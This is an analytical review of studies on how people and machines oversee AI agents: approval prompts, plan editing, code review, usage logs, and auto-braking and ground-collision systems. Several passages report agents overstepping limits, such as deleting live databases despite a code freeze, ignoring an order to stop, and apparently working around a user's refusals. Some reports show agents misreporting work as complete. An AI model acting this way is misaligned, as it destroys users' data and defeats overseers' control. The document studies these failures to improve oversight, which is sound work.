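With a clearer prompt, people caught more problems but also raised more false alarms, which in theory should not have increased. Given its sensitivity, the last group would still have refused about 65% of unsafe requests if it had refused only 8% of harmless ones. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from better judgement, and the rest from a greater readiness to refuse.

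Most of the gain came from giving people the facts, regardless of how they were arranged. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals runs from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, rearranging the facts made no difference, and each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

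Even with the least detailed prompt, these volunteers refused unsafe requests more than three times as often as Anthropic's testers did, although many of the violations were harder to see. The volunteers had nothing else to do and half of the requests were unsafe, which should both make people more watchful, so the ranking of the four prompts is more likely to hold at work than the percentages. The more detailed prompts took 17 seconds longer each, which would add about 14 minutes over 50 prompts.

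### Asking less often

If people tire of prompts, one remedy is to show them fewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of deciding when to ask for permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

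| When the assistant asked | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| When a model judged it necessary | 10.0 | 54% |
| When the participant's own rules required it | 10.9 | 40% |

The model passed ten of the 18 actions to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Unrequested actions made up 70% of the prompts in this filtered group, compared with 39% in the group that saw everything. If people missed unrequested actions mainly because they were rare, the filtered group should have refused more of them, but it refused slightly fewer. Filtering may still help over a working week, because 18 prompts in a few minutes are too few to cause much fatigue or include a long run of harmless requests.

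Participants in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The comparison is uneven because participants who had chosen "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, but the third group still did worst when the actions its rules blocked automatically are counted. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so an overseer's sense of control is little evidence of what she catches.

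Some approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers would welcome it. The blocking rates therefore reflect both what people noticed and what they wanted.

### Supervising a web agent live

People who answer approval prompts can only say yes or no. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, mainly from Microsoft Research, that used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants had more control than approval prompts allow. They could edit the agent's plan, watch the browser and take it over at any time. They were intervening overseers, but they had to run three tasks at once.

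| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Of the 31 attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this. Magentic-UI prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

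These figures aren't catch rates, because they leave out errors that participants corrected along the way and there was no comparison group in which the agent worked alone. They do show that being able to take over is not enough when people divide their attention among three tasks. Many of the participants expected to use such an agent this way.

### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

In the second study, the agent had already finished, and participants judged whether its answer was correct. They used three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

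| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Linked text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to easier tasks.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But a sensible process is common in wrong runs too. For the aquarium question, the right method is to look up the prices, multiply the daily ones by four visits and subtract, and an agent can follow this method but guess the youth price. A reviewer therefore learns almost nothing about the result by checking whether the steps make sense. The flowchart encouraged this check because it showed the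 steps but not how well the agent had carried out each one.

Leaving out the process isn't a good solution either. Some participants felt lost with the checklist and went back to the full record more often than with the other summaries.

The third study therefore combined a checklist with the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and a version of the original for the other four. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old.

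The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a catch rate of 54%. Accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. A plausible cause of the increase in false confidence is that the researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. An independently verified checklist might work better.

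### Where checking breaks down

A larger study shows at which step reviewers fail. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. Participants could read, test and edit the code before handing it over, so unlike many after-the-fact reviewers, they could fix an error before it did any harm.

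They fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). For 26 of these, they went through the following stages:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Any checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 of 71 |
| A check relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 |
| Successful repair | 26 |

The other two repairs came from a general check and from reading the code.

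The biggest loss came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, people ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. One defect made the program ignore refunds. Rerunning the example might not have revealed it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. The sign of this error becomes visible only when the reviewer thinks of the right test, so extra time helps only if she uses it to look for what could be wrong.

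Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. The repair itself must account for some of the difference. People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did extra checks just as often as before, but interpreted them better. Practice may account for part of this improvement. In the search experiments discussed earlier, feedback made people miss more rare targets, because they mostly learned from it that there had been nothing to find. In this experiment, many participants learned from the feedback that they had missed something.

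A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is little more than a reason to run another experiment.

### Editing the plan and correcting the steps

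*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the clearest test of whether letting people correct an agent improves its results. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The 248 participants fell into four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct each action. One group could do neither, which gives the baseline that the first Microsoft study lacked.

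Everyone worked on the same six tasks. The agent's plans were sound for three of them and flawed for the other three.

| Participant's role | Average share of tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Correct the actions | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

None of the differences in the averages was statistically reliable, but there were gains on some tasks and losses on others, which cancelled out. In a currency exchange task, the agent's plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent skipped one of them. No run succeeded without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% succeeded with it. In a task about a trip to Japan, the plan was sound but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. Participants who could correct its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%. Intervening therefore helped on this task, though more than three-quarters of these runs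 still failed.

Participants also damaged good work. For a simple alarm-setting task, the agent's plan was already perfect and succeeded 95% of the time without help. When participants could edit the plan but not the later actions, the success rate fell to 75%. False alarms can therefore do more harm when people can correct an agent, because a needless edit can ruin a task that a needless refusal at an approval prompt would only delay.

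Before a plan was carried out, participants also said whether they trusted it to produce a correct result. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, they distrusted 13% of the flawed ones and 13% of the sound ones, so their sensitivity was about zero. People who can't tell a good plan from a bad one will fix some errors and introduce others, which is roughly what happened in the groups that could edit. *Waypoint* (2026) makes the related point that approving or editing a coding agent's plan doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed it.

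The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A current agent would probably make fewer and less obvious errors on such tasks, so people overseeing it would have less to correct but could still introduce just as many errors of their own.

### Checking along the way

A person who sees a result only at the end may have to restart a long task because of one early mistake. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30, a check at the end means redoing 26 steps, while a check after step 10 means redoing six. Checks also take time, so there is a best interval between them.

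Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time spent checking, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work. In an experiment, 48 people monitored agents and repaired the agents' mistakes, both with checks along the way and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks shortened the tasks by 13.5% on average, and 39 participants preferred them.

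This is good evidence that earlier checks save rework. It is weaker evidence that they help people catch errors, since people can repair errors faster without finding more of them. In a preliminary study by the same team, six of eight participants said that being able to take control still left them uncertain about when to look, which suggests why a takeover button alone may help less than expected.

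### The missing comparison

Researchers have now tested people in each position, but never in all three with the same errors:

| Position | What people have done in experiments | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening overseer | Edited plans, corrected actions, taken over a browser | No catch rate for planted errors in a freely running agent |
| Stopping supervisor | Answered approval prompts | No test of a person who has only a stop button |
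| After-the-fact reviewer | Judged finished answers, tested finished code | No search for patterns across many runs |

The omission of the stop button matters because the button depends on the overseer noticing a problem without being prompted. Stopping can also fail after the overseer notices. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her emails and continued after she told it to stop.

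Studies of people who take over a running agent also tend to describe what those people do rather than score how well they do it. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines measures of how often users step in, how much they do when they step in, when they do so and whether they hand control back. These measures do not show how many errors the users missed.

Anthropic's testers caught 14% at approval prompts, and the reviewers in the third Microsoft study caught 54% in finished answers. These rates don't establish that reviewing works better than approving, because the reviewers knew that their job was to find errors and half of the answers were wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people must therefore assess an agent while it runs. The reviewing studies support the first claim, but none of these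 experiments provides evidence that people catch more errors live, which the second claim needs.

An affordable experiment could compare the three kinds of oversight directly. Researchers could plant the same errors in the same agent runs and give every participant the same side task. One group could take over from the agent, another could only halt it or refuse an action, and the third would read the record afterwards. With 351 people in each group, or 1,053 in total as in Anthropic's study, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points in catch rate. It would also have to count false alarms and measure how much harm each group prevented, because a reviewer who notices every file deletion may still be unable to restore the files.

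## Usage records and interviews from deployed AI agents

Records of people using agents for their own work show how often they approve, refuse and interrupt the agent. The records can't give a catch rate, because nobody plants errors in these sessions. Most of them come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to it.

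### More automatic approval and more interruptions

In early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced people. A *turn* begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

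Anthropic thinks that people change strategy with experience. Beginners approve each action in advance and have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that experienced users check less. They interrupt more often than beginners, so they haven't stopped watching altogether, but this doesn't show that watching makes up for the lost approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

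Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they supply missing context or a correction in about 2.9% of turns.

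The study also compared different people. It covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action individually.

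A rough calculation suggests that the switch to automatic approval can't explain the whole rise. Suppose experience changed nothing except how often people chose automatic approval, and that sessions of both kinds had equally many turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it:

$$0.2 \times 21 + 0.8 \times 1 = 5, \qquad 0.4 \times 21 + 0.6 \times 1 = 9$$

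A gap that wide seems unlikely, so harder tasks or more confident users probably account for part of the rise. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would be a much better test.

By contrast, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent's improvement explains the drop at least as well as less checking would.

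The safest conclusion is that experienced users do supervise agents but inspect a smaller share of what they do. Human involvement also appears to fall as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in at most 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones.

### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask about a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would still approve 99.9% of them. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much stronger evidence of reflex clicking, because the commands in it were dangerous.

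The rejected plans do show that users are willing to refuse an agent. A plan is easier to judge than a command because the user sees it before the work starts, in ordinary language, and can compare it with what she wants. Commands come up during the work, after dozens of others, and often make sense only to someone who has followed the previous steps.

However, a plan also contains more to disagree with, and many rejections may reflect taste, such as a preference for a different software library. In the plan-editing experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, people distrusted sound plans as often as flawed ones. A 39% rejection rate is therefore good evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they reject the right ones.

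Many users avoid the prompts by giving standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written an *allow-rule*, which lets a type of shell command run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a programming language such as Python, which is practically the same, because a Python script can delete a folder just as a shell command can. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share who let the agent run nearly anything without a prompt is either 48% or about 24%.

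Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, is a safer way to avoid prompts. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, since the user must configure each new capability.

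A user who clicks "don't ask again" gives up the approval prompt and can then only interrupt the agent. She also approves commands she hasn't seen yet, usually based on a harmless one.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In August 2026 Anthropic also compared the damage done under manual approval with that done under auto mode's classifier. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had requested the action.

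Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because users chose their own mode. If people follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions give the agent more opportunities to damage a live database, even if the person approving actions is as careful as the classifier. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, since careless users may be the first to give up manual approval.

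Looking only at flagged sessions creates another problem, because the two modes may trigger flags at different rates. Anthropic doesn't give these rates, but suppose for illustration that the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, making auto mode slightly worse.

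Random mistakes by the grading model are less worrying than mistakes it shares with the classifier. Random mistakes tend to obscure a difference between groups, but a grader that resembles the classifier may overlook the same harmful actions that the classifier allowed, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. People would have to grade a sample of the sessions to find out whether this happened.

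Even the 6.3% is a poor measure of human judgement, because so many standing permissions were in use that some of the harmful commands in "manual" sessions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. The result agrees with the tester experiment but adds little to it.

### What developers say they do

Usage records don't show what a person was looking at or why. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on oversight. Respondents could choose several answers.

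| When | What respondents do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Set limits on the agent | 50.5% |
| During the run | Interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary | 69.2% |
| During the run | Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| During the run | Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |
| After the run | Check the result | 52.3% |
| Not at any fixed point | Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |

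At least 9% of respondents both interrupt agents and let them run with little monitoring. They probably do each on different tasks, since 70.1% of respondents pay more attention when the work is important or risky.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent live. Most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which made watching less useful. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that many interruptions happen because the agent is slow or stuck. But a long run is a poor warning sign for destructive actions that take only a second.

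Some of these developers found that correcting an agent didn't work, even when they had noticed a problem. One said that an agent given better directions midway "doesn't get back on track", so the developer stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. This developer could steer the agent but mostly just stopped it. Little was lost because the tasks were small and easy to restart.

The developers put more effort into preparing for a run. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions for each project. They also drafted plans with the agent, divided large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves. One learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, made a different one elsewhere. Planning can prevent such errors,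 but it doesn't help anyone notice when an agent departs from the plan.

For later review, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

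Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to too much information. That is fair for a throwaway prototype. It is harder to accept for the tests, because defective code passed every test supplied in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most dangerous habit, since people then check least where they are least able to recognise an error. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

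Some developers were far stricter. One read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would rely on that developer's knowledge of the code when deciding how to combine it with other systems.

People probably overstate how carefully they oversee agents when they report on themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Both studies also relied on volunteers, and 12 of the 17 developers in the earlier one worked for the same company.

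### One fly for the whole group

Reading what an agent did can reveal an error that isn't apparent from its answer. The clearest example is the fly analysis described earlier, in which an agent used one fly to represent a whole group and still gave an acceptable answer. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. For the fly task, software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame of a video.

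The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speeds separately with a small light on and with it off, then average those results across the group. The agent skipped the first step and used the speeds of one fly, which had plenty of data, for all the others.

In an invented example, the light speeds up five flies by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 millimetres per second, an average of 5. An agent that copies the third fly's result to every fly gets the average exactly right, but if it copies the fifth fly's result, its answer is 60% too high. Copying one fly also removes all variation between flies, which could make a chance result look certain in a later analysis.

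The researchers found the shortcut afterwards, in code that someone watching live could also have seen. But a live observer would have had to notice a missing step while the agent was still working, whereas a later reviewer has time to compare the procedure with the method line by line.

In Microsoft's experiments with a web agent, people made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. A reviewer therefore has to spend time checking both the method and the result.

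The laboratory's researchers were unusually well placed to find such an error because they knew the right method and were looking for faults in agents. Passi and Singh don't report how often agents take this kind of shortcut. In ordinary research, nobody would have a reference answer, and people might not look further if the number seemed plausible.

### Who reviews agent-written code

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project through a *pull request*, which others can examine before someone merges it into the main code. The change doesn't affect the main code until then, so a reviewer who can block the merge is a stopping supervisor who can take as long as she wants.

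*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the rest, 59% were reviewed only by other AI systems, 10% only by people, and 31% by both, so people had reviewed 16% of the total.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people reviewed the agents' almost as often as the humans', at 30% and 31%. The low overall figure must come largely from projects where people review little or where only agents contribute.

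Ordinary review made up 94% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code, but 66% of their comments on agent-written code. This category was broad and included a bare "looks good to me". In most of the other comments on agent-written code, reviewers told an agent to fix or rerun something. They may have read the code carefully before doing so, so the difference doesn't prove that people examined agent-written code less well.

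*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the 14% for human-written code. This 14% can't be compared directly with the figures from Duma and colleagues, who included unmerged pull requests and found far less human review even of human-written code.

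Much of the new review may not be independent. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work reviewed the code, compared with 21.5% for the corresponding self-review of human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues warn that whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. I would not count that developer as independent, because someone who gave the instructions may miss in review what they overlooked when giving them.

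A person can also review every change and look less closely each time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. They compared reviews from the beginning and end of each person's record:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
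| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The pull requests did not get shorter, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers probably became habituated, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more but still inspected the code as closely as before.

That argument is not convincing, because a reviewer who has good reason to trust a source can sensibly spend less time checking it. Reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer faults, so better code would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise in approval with experience, but it draws on the same collection of pull requests, so it isn't independent confirmation.

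The studies by Agarwal and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues measured different things, although their results seem to conflict. One measured whether any person reviewed a change, and the other followed how the same people reviewed changes. The study periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025.

Some evidence suggests that AI-generated code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more faults.

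To learn whether review works, researchers would need to know how many defects reached the reviewers and how many the reviewers missed. Approval rates and comment counts don't show either number.

### Orders to stop and damage found afterwards

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which offers a platform for building software, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin that held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which should have prevented any change to live systems.

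The stop came before the damage, so human reaction time was not the problem. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database. A supervisor who relies on such a freeze is protected only if the agent obeys it.

Refusing a request can also fail because the agent finds another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner believed it had found a way around the refusals. This is one person's recollection, and the alternative route may have been harmless. Agents normally look for another way when a user blocks an action, which is useful if the user objected only to that action. If she objected to the goal, she has to stop the whole run.

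Nobody at PocketOS had a chance to refuse the deletion. The founder, Jeremy Crane, found the damage afterwards and asked the agent what had happened. It answered with a rule from its instructions never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks, as quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent had deleted the database through the cloud provider's programming interface, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover the deletion. The agent's answer is also poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact without any record of its reasons.

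The same command erased the backups stored alongside the database. TechRepublic reported that PocketOS restored its service from a three-month-old backup, and Crane wrote that the company was rebuilding what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, the cloud provider, told Live Science that it had restored the data and that it keeps disaster backups in addition to users' own. These accounts could all be true if PocketOS ran on the old backup until Railway recovered the newer data.

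Crane could therefore undo most of the damage to the data, but only because Railway apparently had copies that the agent's command didn't reach. Car-rental firms still had to manage without their booking records for 30 hours.

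## Machines in the overseer's position

Few people could have stopped a nine-second deletion, but a program that checks each command before it runs could have refused it. Some limits on oversight arise because people react slowly and get tired. Others affect any overseer, including a machine, because the sign of an error may be missing or ambiguous.

Machines have done best at taking over within seconds, a task for which Bainbridge thought an automatic response was the only option. The two systems with the longest records mostly correct a human driver or pilot rather than another machine, but they have the overseer's job of intervening and face the same time limit.

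### Braking for the driver

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, radar or both to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. It usually warns the driver first, then brakes if she doesn't respond.

A fast system can wait for better evidence. In one US government test, a car travelling at 45 mph approaches another travelling at 20 mph, so the gap closes at 11.2 metres per second. With the same braking as in the lorry example, the car needs 8.3 metres to match the slower car's speed, and a system with no delay could wait until 0.75 seconds before impact. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react must start reacting 2.75 seconds before impact. At that point many drivers are about to brake or change lanes anyway, so an overseer that always intervened that early would raise many false alarms.

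MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) provides the best evidence on crashes. It matched data on 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 American states. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 46% for the oldest models and 52% for the newest. Drivers avoid most such crashes themselves, and the system seems to prevent about half of the rest. The true share may be higher, because MITRE knew which cars had the system but not whether it was switched on.

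Automatic braking helped less when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle or a bus. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians and other non-motorists by only 9%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 14%. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reported a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

Newer systems detect pedestrians better at night. In night-time tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, performance rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. But high-visibility clothing, which makes pedestrians easier for human drivers to see, caused some systems to stop detecting them entirely.

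Crash records contain little information about false alarms, because a car that brakes needlessly rarely ends up in a police report. False alarms could also make automatic braking look better at preventing pedestrian crashes than it is, because MITRE used the number of cars struck from behind to measure how much each group of cars was on the road. If needless braking made equipped cars 5% more likely to be struck from behind, the true reduction in pedestrian crashes would be about 4% instead of 9%. The San Antonio crash showed the risk of avoiding false alarms, since Ford had limited automatic braking at high speed to prevent them.

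### Pulling up for the pilot

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Hard turns can make a pilot pass out, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) combines the aircraft's satellite position with a digital map of the terrain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up immediately. When any further delay would bring that path too close to the ground, the system takes control and pulls up.

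Suppose an F-16 is diving at 250 metres per second, at an angle of 30 degrees, and can curve upwards at four times the acceleration of gravity. It loses about 210 metres of height before it levels out, so the computer can wait until the aircraft is just above that height. A pilot who takes 2 seconds to react loses another 250 metres, so he or she must start reacting at about 460 metres. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a system that took over at 460 metres would interrupt many safe attacks.

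Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in about the first ten years after the US Air Force introduced it in late 2014. DefenceTalk reported that an official had projected, before the introduction, that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life. The system has therefore already saved more people than projected, and the Air Force was still extending and upgrading it in 2026.

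Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but its figures are consistent with an older official count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Neither count includes false alarms or gives a catch rate, which would require the number of times an equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway. According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when it has to, and pilots can override it. Testers carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, which is good evidence that the manoeuvre works but doesn't show how often the system pulls up needlessly in service.

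Collisions are unusually easy for a machine to catch, because it can predict them from speed and distance, and nobody wants them. Whether an AI agent's refund or deletion is an error depends on the task, so a machine that oversees agents has to judge whether each action fits the task.

### The same failed runs, live and afterwards

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave the same agent errors to AI models in different oversight positions. No experiment has done this with people as the overseers.

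Canale and Soulis had small models work as agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, with tasks that included compensating customers for late deliveries and handling product recalls. A program compared the final state with the correct one, down to the cent. They kept 62 failed runs. In each, the agent had also failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task and rarely recovered when restarted partway through.

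An after-the-fact overseer read the whole record, knew that the run had failed, and chose one step at which to replace the agent's action. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a live overseer saw the run so far and could let the agent proceed or substitute a different action. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end. This resembles an approval prompt, except that the overseer could correct the action as well as refuse it.

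Canale and Soulis scored each intervention as follows:

1. Their software restored the office to its exact state before the chosen step by repeating the agent's earlier actions and checking that every result matched the record.
2. It carried out the overseer's replacement action, and the agent then continued alone. The overseer couldn't send the agent any advice. The software repeated this five times.
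3. As a *placebo*, it restored the same state and continued five times with the agent's original action.
4. The score was the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

The placebo is necessary because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try. When the software restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

In one run, the agent had issued refunds for late deliveries but sent the customer an email that failed the check. Several overseers replaced the email. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of the five placebo runs:

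$$\left(\frac{5}{5} - \frac{1}{5}\right) \times 100 = +80 \text{ points}$$

Another overseer changed a refund one step earlier and made the outcome worse. None of its five continuations succeeded, but three of the placebo runs did, so it scored −60.

This method has an advantage over checking whether an overseer names the same faulty step as a human expert. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that a rule that always picked the last step, without reading the run, matched expert or other existing labels in 67% to 96% of cases. In ReplayRCA, however, forcing one model to pick the last step lowered its score by 17 points.

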